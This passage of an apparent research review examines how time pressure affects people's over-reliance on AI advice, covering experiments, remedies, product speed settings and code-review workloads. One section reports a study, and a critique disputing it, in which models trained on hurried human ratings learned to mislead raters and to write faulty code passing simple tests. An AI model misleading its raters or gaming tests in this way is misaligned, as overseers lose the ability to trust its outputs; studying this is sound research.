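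The evidence that an accurate chatbot reduces the accuracy lost to time pressure is much weaker. Across all participants in the three studies combined, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and with an accurate one. Only the frequent users lost less, and their loss was just as small when the chatbot was wrong, so correct answers can't explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that people who copy the chatbot's answers score about the same however much time they have.

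The frequent users also chose how often to consult the chatbot after learning whether they had a time limit, so those with a limit may differ from those without one. The loss is also no longer smaller when measured in odds instead of percentages. An accurate chatbot multiplied the odds of a right answer by 7.98 without the limit and by 7.94 with it. The same proportional drop in odds takes fewer points off a score of 80% than one near 50%.

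A chatbot can probably be less reliable and still be worth using when time is short. By a rough calculation from the table, frequent users would do as well as people working alone if the chatbot were right 44% of the time with no time limit, or 35% of the time with a 30-second limit. The threshold is lower under time pressure because people can then solve only a third of the puzzles themselves, so wrong advice replaces fewer correct answers. This assumes that frequent users would have scored the same as everyone else without the chatbot.

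People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, and the time limit did not detectably change this relationship. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so using the chatbot may also have influenced their trust.

### Essays with 10 or 30 minutes

Time pressure may matter more when a task involves a lot of reading. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to write an essay as if they were city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle claims over water it had contaminated. The evidence was in seven documents, some more relevant or trustworthy than others. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot study with no time limit had taken about 20.

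Participants had either no chatbot or one that could draw on all seven documents, available for the first third of the time, the last third, or throughout. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, made-up information and repetition. The table gives average scores, adjusted for differences such as how often people used chatbots.

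| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The best time to have the chatbot clearly depended on the time allowed (p < 0.001 for the interaction). The evidence that the chatbot helped hurried writers at all is weaker. With 10 minutes, people who had it from the start scored significantly higher than those who got it late, but not significantly higher than those who never had it. The late group had little more than three minutes with the chatbot, and 38% of them described being unable to use it effectively. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly.

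People who started alone gained 3 to 4 points from the extra 20 minutes, while those who had the chatbot from the start gained about 1. Zhi and colleagues counted the arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. With 30 minutes, people who started alone averaged about two, while those who had the chatbot from the start added almost none. People who had the chatbot for the full 30 minutes remembered less of the documents and were worse at judging which sources to trust than people who never had it.

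In testing, the researchers found no case where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so people were not over-relying on it in the sense of following wrong advice. The possible harm was that they stopped looking for arguments of their own. With 10 minutes, they had little chance of finding many anyway, so starting with the chatbot was reasonable. With 30 minutes, they may have missed arguments they would have found alone. They might not have noticed, since people rated their own critical thinking about the same whenever they had the chatbot.

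### Developers with one hour or four

Follow rates are hard to apply to programming, where a developer may copy part of an AI's code, rewrite another part and ask for another version. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much work the AI saves. Software records a developer's clicks, keystrokes and screen, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. For each step that involved AI, a model then writes the steps an average person would have taken without it. This produces a counterfactual workflow, an estimate of how the job would have gone without AI.

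If the developer took n steps and the counterfactual workflow has m, then

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Suppose a developer takes six steps, one of which is asking an AI to write a login page. If writing the page by hand would have taken five steps, the counterfactual workflow has ten steps, and the score is (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4. The score's accuracy depends on how well the model estimated those five steps. When 20 participants rated a sample of such estimates about their own work, they found more than 85% at least moderately plausible.

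In one experiment, 40 freelance developers each built a small web application, such as a recipe finder, using any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The average offloading score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). Developers with one hour reused the AI's output almost unchanged in 25.6% of the interactions examined, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. They rejected it in 15.6% of interactions, compared with 22.8% for the four-hour group.

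Developers given one hour took about as many AI-assisted steps as those given four (17 and 18), but they seem to have handed the AI larger pieces of the job. By a rough calculation from the averages, each AI-assisted step replaced about eight steps of human work in the one-hour group and five in the four-hour group.

Some of the difference in scores may come from manual work, because developers with four hours also took about 25 more steps by hand. If a developer in the one-hour group had used the AI in the same way and then spent another 25 steps testing and polishing, the score would have fallen from about 0.45 to 0.41. That drop is more than a quarter of the gap between the groups.

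Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to test their measure, not the effect of time pressure. They took it as established that time pressure increases reliance and treated the higher score as a sign that the measure works, so the result can't also confirm that assumption. Some of the research they cite for it is less clear than they suggest. In the face-matching and pathology experiments, for example, changes in people's own judgments could explain much of the apparent rise in reliance.

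Other measures gave weaker results. The share of code that came from AI was 15.2% with a one-hour limit and 5.2% with a four-hour limit, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Developers found the task about equally demanding under both limits. Perhaps an hour did not feel especially short, or the AI did the extra work.

The offloading score also doesn't measure whether the AI's code was right or whether relying on it was a mistake. To look for harm, the researchers asked developers ten questions about how their own programs worked. Developers with higher offloading scores tended to give poorer answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.145) and could easily be due to chance in a group of 40.

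The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded 11 people who had moderate or high scores but still understood their programs well. Removing people who contradict a pattern will always make it look stronger, so this is weak evidence for using the score to identify over-reliance. Five of the 11 reported using AI for features they did not know how to build. They may have learned from the AI, in which case heavy use did not stop them from understanding their programs.

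### Raters with a few minutes per answer

People who grade AI answers are often short of time too, and their mistakes can affect later models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If hurried raters approve answers that merely look right, the language model may learn to make its answers look right.

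Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Some raters had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, after seeing a model's argument for one of them. Others had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The table shows how often both groups accepted wrong answers before and after the model's training.

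| Task | Time limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model built for the task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, so training seemed to have made them more persuasive without making them more accurate. Raters were not trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

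Later work has cast serious doubt on the training results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and reported major bugs. They believe these made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human ratings can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but the 2024 figures are no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for hurried raters to catch.

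The programming experiment also differed from ordinary RLHF more than the paper's title suggests. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests per program. The reward was therefore similar to the shortcut that hurried raters take, and the model learned to write faulty programs that passed such tests.

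The bugs concern the training, so they do not undermine the raters' judgments of the untrained models. On the passage questions, raters accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers even before training, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. These percentages cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which were probably harder than average. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters had three minutes, so they could do little more than search the passage for support and read the model's argument.

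Wen and colleagues never varied the time limits, so their experiment cannot show how many more errors the raters would have caught with 15 minutes instead of three. The three-minute limit may have contributed to the missed errors, especially since the dataset's correct answers came from people who had no time limit, but some of the arguments might have fooled the raters even with more time.

### When lower trust does not lead to more editing

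A warning that an AI's answer may be wrong is useful only if people have time to act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interface that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and shows which claims match the source papers and which relevant points the answer leaves out. In an experiment, 26 NASA researchers each edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration, using this interface for one and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other. The instructions suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft.

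PaperTrail lowered trust in the language model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.015). But participants edited the drafts about as much as before. The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

ignoring common words such as "the". If a draft has 150 such words and the editor replaces 30, reliance is 0.8. It averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations, a difference that could be due to chance. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, this relationship almost disappeared.

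More than half of the participants mentioned time constraints as a barrier. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail made this worse by taking about 90 seconds to answer each new question, although it answered prepared questions immediately. Participants sent an average of about four messages per draft. If all four were new questions, they would have spent about six of their 20 minutes waiting.

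These comments make time pressure a plausible explanation, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not vary the time available. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary interface. They were unpaid volunteers working with unfamiliar papers, so they had little reason to perfect the text. With only 26 people, the experiment could have missed a modest change in editing. The researchers excluded another 12 people, some of whom had rushed through without using the tools or had given up on them because of the delays. Time pressure may have affected these people's behaviour most.

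The amount of editing also doesn't show whether people relied on the drafts too much, because it doesn't measure whether the edits improved them. Someone who changes nothing gets a reliance score of 1, whether they checked every claim and found no errors or never read the draft. One participant made no edits but had asked the chatbot several questions to check whether its answers were accurate.

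## Ways to reduce over-reliance when time is short

A remedy for over-reliance can itself take up scarce time, as PaperTrail's slow replies did, so evaluators need to measure both the errors it prevents and the time it takes. If a checklist adds 10 seconds to every case and prevents one error in every 50 cases, it takes 500 seconds to prevent each error. That may be worthwhile when an error means the wrong cancer drug, but not when it means a misfiled invoice. Evaluators also need to count any new errors the remedy causes, because people who become more suspicious may reject good advice.

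The main experiments tested only some remedies on people who were short of time.

| Remedy | Tested under a time limit? |
|---|---|
| Showing advice after the person's own answer | Yes, and without a limit |
| Explaining the advice | Yes, and without a limit |
| Adapting the help to the person | Yes, but only under a limit |
| Paying a bonus for working without the AI | Yes, but only under a limit |
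| Rewards with immediate feedback | No |
| Penalties for wrong answers | No |
| Confidence labels | No |

### Answering before seeing the advice

Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts quick, habitual thinking so that people analyse the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic time-outs in medicine as other examples, and notes that people often find the most effective ones frustrating. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing functions tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

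*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* tested how the order of AI advice affected people playing doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another for a suggested 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned red at zero, but participants could keep working.

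In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks that alternated between having the clocks and not having them. People who had worked with the clocks stayed fast after the clocks were removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked for a full 20 minutes either with the clocks or without them. Over-reliance in the table is the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed.

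| | No advice | Advice first | Advice after own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no clocks | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score, clocks | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle, clocks | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Over-reliance, no clocks | – | 41% | 36% |
| Over-reliance, clocks | – | 59% | 44% |

Time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 points (p = 0.008) when the advice was shown first. This is clearer evidence that hurrying makes people follow bad advice than the face-matching or chatbot experiments provided. Some of the increase may have been sensible, since people scored much lower without advice when they were rushed and so had more reason to defer to the AI.

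Without clocks, seeing the advice before or after answering made no significant difference. With clocks, answering first cut over-reliance by 15 percentage points but took 14 seconds more per puzzle. Scores rose by only 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, each extra point earned took about 700 seconds. The gain was small partly because only 40% of recommendations fell short of the best answer, and half of those still earned half a point.

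By a rough calculation, a hurried participant who saw the advice first would treat 29 alien patients in 20 minutes and score 21.7 points, while one who answered first would treat 22 and score 16.6. Answering first would be better only if a lost point mattered more than about twice as much as an earned one. This assumes that more patients are always waiting, as they were in the experiment. If only 20 came in during those 20 minutes, a participant who answered first would still have time to treat them all.

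### Adapting the help to the person

Some people consistently followed bad advice much more than others. When the researchers split participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. Under time pressure, the less reliant half outscored both the AI and the people who worked alone, while the more reliant half did no better than the AI. Sorting people this way partly guarantees that result, because following less bad advice raises the score. But much the same pattern appeared when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

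The best time to give advice also seemed to differ between the two halves. Some participants received a random mixture of no advice, advice first and advice afterwards. Under time pressure, the more reliant half of this group scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when it came afterwards. The less reliant half did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. These comparisons were exploratory, with perhaps two dozen people in each half.

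Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried to identify over-reliers quickly and change the help they received. They used probe questions, on which the AI deliberately gave a wrong answer to see whether the person followed it. In an experiment with 147 people working under time pressure, two probes were enough to classify people with 92% accuracy. Easy probes worked better than hard ones, because almost anyone might follow bad advice on a hard puzzle. Personality questionnaires and response times did not improve the classification. The 92% figure may be too high, since the researchers seem to have included the probes when they measured how much each person over-relied.

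A second experiment with 526 people adapted the help after two probes, which took about six minutes to reach. Over-reliers saw advice before answering when the AI was certain and no advice when it was uncertain. Everyone else saw advice before answering, except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain. On those, they saw it after giving their own answer. The table compares this policy with always showing advice first. Scores are in percentage points above or below the AI's own.

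| | Score, adapted help | Score, advice first | Seconds, adapted help | Seconds, advice first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliers | +3 | −3 | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| Others | +5 | +9 | 50.6 | 43.5 |
| Everyone | +4 | +4 | 42.2 | 38.1 |

Over-reliers gained 6 points for an extra 1.5 seconds per puzzle, or about 25 seconds per point. That is far better than 700 seconds per point, but a real system could not match it. The researchers defined the AI as uncertain exactly when its answer was wrong, so the policy hid all of the wrong recommendations from over-reliers and none of the right ones. The gain would be smaller with an AI that is sometimes confidently wrong.

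The adapted help did not significantly improve accuracy for participants as a whole, and it slowed the less reliant ones by seven seconds a puzzle. It may also have made them less careful, since they followed 41% of wrong recommendations, compared with 18% among similar people who kept receiving a random mixture of help. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learned to verify the AI's answers when the help was mixed, and that six minutes of it was too short for the habit to form. In the earlier experiment, where everyone had ten minutes of mixed help, less reliant people followed only 22% of wrong recommendations afterwards. If this explanation is right, an employer could give staff varied practice before a shift, when there is more time, without changing the help during the shift.

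### Rewards, feedback and "I don't know"

Rewards and immediate feedback might make people more careful without any change to the advice. In their Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people the same kind of reasoning puzzles and unreliable chatbot as in their other experiments. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed 92.2% of its right ones, compared with 87.6%. The gap between how often people followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones was therefore 34.5 percentage points with rewards and feedback, compared with 7.6 in the control group.

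Rewards and feedback improved people's handling of right and wrong advice more than any other remedy here, but Study 3 tested them without a time limit. Participants who received them did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot (64.2% compared with 42.4%), so they probably spotted more of its mistakes because they had worked harder on the puzzles. A 30-second countdown like the one in Study 2 could prevent that extra effort. Shaw and Nave also introduced the money and the feedback together, so it's unclear which one mattered. A company can easily pay for right answers, but it often doesn't learn which ones were right until weeks later.

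Someone with no time to check an answer could say "I don't know" and pass the question to a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people rarely say this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it.

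Across the experiments without money at stake, people with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people with the AI were also surer of their answers (76 out of 100, compared with 30). Displaying the advice automatically, as many search engines do, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

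Three of the experiments gave some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the version that reminded people of these stakes before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% with the AI and from 32% to 41% without it. People also consulted the AI less often, and their accuracy with it rose from 11% to 16%. They still answered far too often and, by a rough calculation, would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it.

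People who had the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 74 on average. Under these terms, answering pays when confidence is above 50%, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. A penalty makes people demand more certainty before they answer, but it doesn't help them see when that certainty is misplaced. The effect may also be smaller, and less harmful, with an AI that is usually right. None of the five experiments tested time pressure.

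### Paying people to work alone

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary payment rules can make it rational to accept advice that is worse than one's own judgment. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and working out the answer takes effort worth 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80% of the time is better off accepting any AI answer that is at least 63% likely to be right, even though their own answer could be more reliable. A bonus for solving the problem correctly without the AI can remove this incentive. The bonus has to equal the value of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, which is 1.25 pence here.

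The researchers tested such bonuses on 180 people who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose from 16 categories themselves. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the averages.

| Payment for a right answer | Accepted the AI's answer | Photographs finished | Accuracy | Right answers in five minutes |
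|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p | 50.5% | 25.4 | 64.3% | 16.3 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it alone | 13.0% | 26.9 | 63.2% | 17.0 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it alone when the AI was less confident | 19.9% | 23.6 | 65.3% | 15.4 |

Holstein and colleagues favour the targeted bonus because it produced the highest accuracy. But people with that bonus finished the fewest photographs, so they also gave the fewest right answers. They made about one fewer error and gave about one fewer right answer than people on the ordinary payment. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the unfinished photographs.

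The gain in accuracy is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports a t statistic of 5.04 for a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small should give a t of about 0.5, so the gain could easily be due to chance. On the photographs that people usually judged better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus. This result is more promising but still uncertain in groups of this size.

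The fall in acceptance is much too large to be chance, but it exaggerates how independently people worked. Some participants admitted choosing to "solve" a photograph when they already agreed with the AI, just to collect the bonus. Answers that matched the AI's after a choice to work alone were much more common with the flat bonus than with the ordinary payment (45% compared with 17%). Not all of these were attempts to game the system, because people who judge a photograph honestly will often agree with the AI. But a company that counted clicks on "accept" would conclude that it had nearly eliminated reliance on the AI, when many employees were choosing to work alone and then copying the AI's answer.

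The model also accounts for effort only as a burden on the worker. If spending a minute on one photograph leaves another unclassified, the employer loses out too, and accepting a slightly worse answer from the AI may be best for both. Everyone in this experiment had five minutes, so the results do not show whether the bonuses would work better or worse with more time.

### High stakes and haste

Short deadlines and penalties for mistakes are both often described as pressure, but they can have opposite effects on how long people think. Haduong and Smith tested them separately in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), asking 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. For eight reviews, they earned 50 cents per right answer. For another eight, they also lost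 80 cents per wrong answer. For the remaining eight, they earned the 50 cents only if they finished within 30 seconds.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. People do little better than chance at this task, so taking more care may not have given them any more useful information. The same threat might be worth the extra time on a task where checking reveals errors.

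The 30-second limit cut the time people took per review from 30 seconds to about 20, and their accuracy fell. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more heavily on the AI, and one participant said so. But when people had an explanation of the advice, the limit made them worse both at keeping a right answer against bad advice and at correcting a wrong answer with good advice. Greater reliance alone would have made them better at correcting wrong answers. The results look more like people became worse at telling good advice from bad, but this is tentative because the type of pressure predicted accuracy in the statistical analysis and did not predict either measure of reliance.

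On average, people left 10 of their 30 seconds unused. Haduong and Smith suggest slowing such people down, which might have no downside if they have time to spare.

Explanations written by ChatGPT helped people use the advice when there was no added pressure, but either kind of pressure cancelled the benefit. The explanations were hard to check because ChatGPT could have justified either verdict on the same review. According to *AI Watchdog*, five earlier experiments with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. That condition probably matters even more when people are in a hurry, and it may explain why greater transparency did not protect hurried operators in the vehicle experiment.

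### Confidence labels

A confidence label takes about a second to read, so it could be the quickest remedy if it told people which answers to doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right on half of the puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five.

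Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was helpful and by 2 points when it was misleading. Misleading labels made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one that the AI seemed sure of. They also made the AI seem unsure of some right answers, and people who had started with a wrong answer then usually kept it.

Every high-confidence answer in the helpful set was right. Fregosi and colleagues call the labels in that set calibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes wrong when it is highly confident. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to the maximum that labels could produce than to what a typical well-calibrated model would provide. No group saw the same advice without labels, so the experiment shows that people respond to displayed confidence, but not that displaying it leaves them better off.

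The experiment did not vary time pressure. Holstein and colleagues showed confidence to people with a five-minute limit, but they showed it to everyone, so we can't tell its effect from their results either. In principle, good labels should be especially useful to someone who can check only a few answers. Suppose a clerk has 100 answers from an AI, of which 15 are wrong, and time to check 20. If the AI marks 20 answers as low-confidence and 12 of those are wrong, she can find all 12 by checking the marked answers. If the labels are unrelated to accuracy, she will find about three in the same time.

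## Evidence from products and workplaces

In the experiments, researchers set the machine's response speed and people's deadlines. In ordinary use, a chatbot's speed depends on a setting chosen by the user or the company, and an employer or client sets the user's deadline. This makes causes harder to identify, but the consequences are real and many more people are involved. A billion people a week were using ChatGPT by August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

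### Choosing a speed

Paying ChatGPT users choose a speed with a slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that Instant, Medium, High and Extra High all use GPT-6 Sol with increasing amounts of thinking, while Pro uses GPT-6 Astra. Moving from Extra High to Pro therefore changes the model as well as the thinking budget. People on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of an earlier family, and can press a "Think" button to make it reason for longer.

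Claude users choose an effort level from Low to Max. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* notes that each model has a recommended level, marked "Default" in the menu. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model adjusts how much it thinks for each request, so two answers at the same level can involve very different amounts of reasoning.

GPT-5.6 also has a setting called "ultra", which runs four agents in parallel. OpenAI says that it produces stronger results sooner on demanding tasks.

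OpenAI had earlier used a router to automatically choose a suitable model for each question. The Decoder reported that the company later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, who then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default. OpenAI said feedback showed that these users preferred the standard chat. The router had also sent conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. OpenAI defended removing this safeguard by citing GPT-5.2 Instant's better scores on safety tests.

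In January 2026, Google added an "Answer now" button to its Gemini app, which stops the model's thinking and produces an answer at once. Reports disagree about which model then answers. Google vice-president Josh Woodward wrote that it was Gemini 3 Flash, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026). But *Gemini możesz teraz poganiać. Tylko może się to na tobie zemścić*, on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, cites a check by 9to5Google that found Gemini kept the user's selected model.

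The two accounts conflict only for Gemini's Pro mode, because its Thinking mode already used Gemini 3 Flash. Pro users get the more advanced model's best answer so far if the button only cuts the reasoning short, but they get a lighter model's answer, despite having chosen the stronger one, if it switches models. Google's help guide to the app, *Use Gemini Apps*, doesn't mention the button.

### What companies disclose

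The help guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google match speed settings to kinds of task but give no accuracy figures, so users can't learn from them how much accuracy they lose by choosing a faster setting. Anthropic, for example, recommends Low and Medium for routine tasks and Max for difficult work where correctness is critical. Anthropic's tutorial *What does Claude's effort setting control* also warns users about overthinking, but the warning is hard to act on without knowing how often overthinking happens.

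The system card for GPT-5.6, the technical report that accompanies the model, plots performance as a curve across effort levels instead of giving a single score. Users with a latency budget need this kind of disclosure. However, in August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own version of GPT-5.6 Sol, tuned for everyday conversation, so the curve may not describe the model people were using in ChatGPT.

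Published scores often come from settings that few people use. In the system card for the August version, OpenAI says it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, to reflect "the vast majority of usage", and capability tests at maximum effort. Each choice suits its purpose, since a company looking for dangerous abilities should want to know the most a model can do. But a capability score at maximum effort is a poor guide to the accuracy most users will get.

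In an August announcement about everyday accuracy, OpenAI said that on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. It did not give the older model's error rate. If that rate was 20%, Sol's would be 6.4% and Luna's 7.6%. If it was 50%, they would be 16% and 19%. OpenAI also reported the improvement by model, not by thinking level, so a subscriber can't tell how many more errors to expect at the Instant level than at High.

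The ARC Prize Foundation, an outside tester that runs a set of reasoning tests, published GPT-6 Astra's results at every reasoning level it tested. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's own test software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A score can therefore depend heavily on the software around the model as well as on its thinking time, and people using an ordinary chat window may not have either setup.

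Users also need to know which model answered. Anthropic displays the selected model and effort level beside the send button, and shows a timer while Claude thinks. Google also displays the selected model. But the selected model doesn't always write the reply. When subscribers to ChatGPT's $200 plan use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 with medium thinking. People who reach other thinking limits may also get a different model. Google's subscribers can use Flash-Lite, a fast model, after reaching their limit. Neither company's guide explains whether these replies are labelled with the model that wrote them.

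TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* warns that users may not realise different prompts can trigger different models. The Decoder doubts that a choice of five thinking levels will help users get more out of ChatGPT, noting that they largely ignored its earlier model switcher.

### A change of default at Anthropic

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on March 4, 2026, because long waits sometimes made the program appear frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The change was close to the invented case of a provider that quietly cuts its model's thinking budget, except that Anthropic announced it.

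Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the effort selector more visible, but most people stayed on medium effort. It restored the higher default on April 7 and called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff".

The complaints show that at least some users noticed a drop in quality. It is harder to tell why most users kept the medium setting. They may have been satisfied with it, or they may have ignored the notices. Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Anthropic's desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic product, so some users had no choice. Fortune also reported complaints that Anthropic had not been open enough about the change. Anthropic's Boris Cherny rejected those complaints.

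Two other changes make the effect of lower effort hard to isolate. From March 26 to April 10, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful. From April 16 to 20, Claude was instructed to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more detail, which hurt the quality of its code. Only complaints from before March 26 can be attributed to the lower effort alone. Anthropic had trouble identifying the causes because neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

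### What product tests can measure

Companies usually judge changes in speed by giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing what they do, a method that search engines established. In 2009 Jake Brutlag of Google reported that delaying search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds reduced searches per person by 0.2% to 0.6%. Users given the longest delay still searched slightly less after it ended.

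These experiments showed that people dislike waiting, but they did not measure whether people believed the results or whether the results were trustworthy. Usage can rise when quality falls. In 2012 Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug that made Bing's search results much worse. People had to search again, which raised searches per person by more than 10%, and they clicked on more advertisements, which raised revenue per person by more than 30%.

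A chatbot's mistakes can be harder to notice than a bad page of search results. Suppose a company compares a slow version and a fast version on 1,000 questions each. The slow one gets 50 wrong, and users notice half of these and give 25 thumbs-down. The fast one gets 80 wrong, but its answers are short and confident, so users notice only a quarter and give 20 thumbs-down. Complaints fall by a fifth, while unnoticed errors rise from 25 to 60. People who like the shorter wait may also come back more often, so every figure the company collects could make the worse version look better.

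The preference OpenAI cited when it removed the router has the same limitation. Free users may have preferred fast answers because the slower ones were no better for their questions, or because they didn't notice the errors in the fast ones. A company could find out by having experts grade a random sample of answers from each version and recording which wrong answers users acted on. This would measure over-reliance as well as satisfaction.

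### Reviewing twice as much code

Programming offers better records than most work, because software keeps track of who approved each change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that developers should use AI to double the number of code changes they completed within a year. They reached this target in the tenth month. By then the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

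The number of changes across the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

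These percentages understate the increase in code that went without human review, because the total number of changes also grew. By a rough calculation, for every 100 changes before the target there were 310 afterwards. The number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65.

The doubled workload makes haste a plausible explanation, but He and colleagues did not measure how many minutes reviewers spent on each change. The company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so a missing human review may reflect that policy rather than a hurried reviewer. Reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without commenting.

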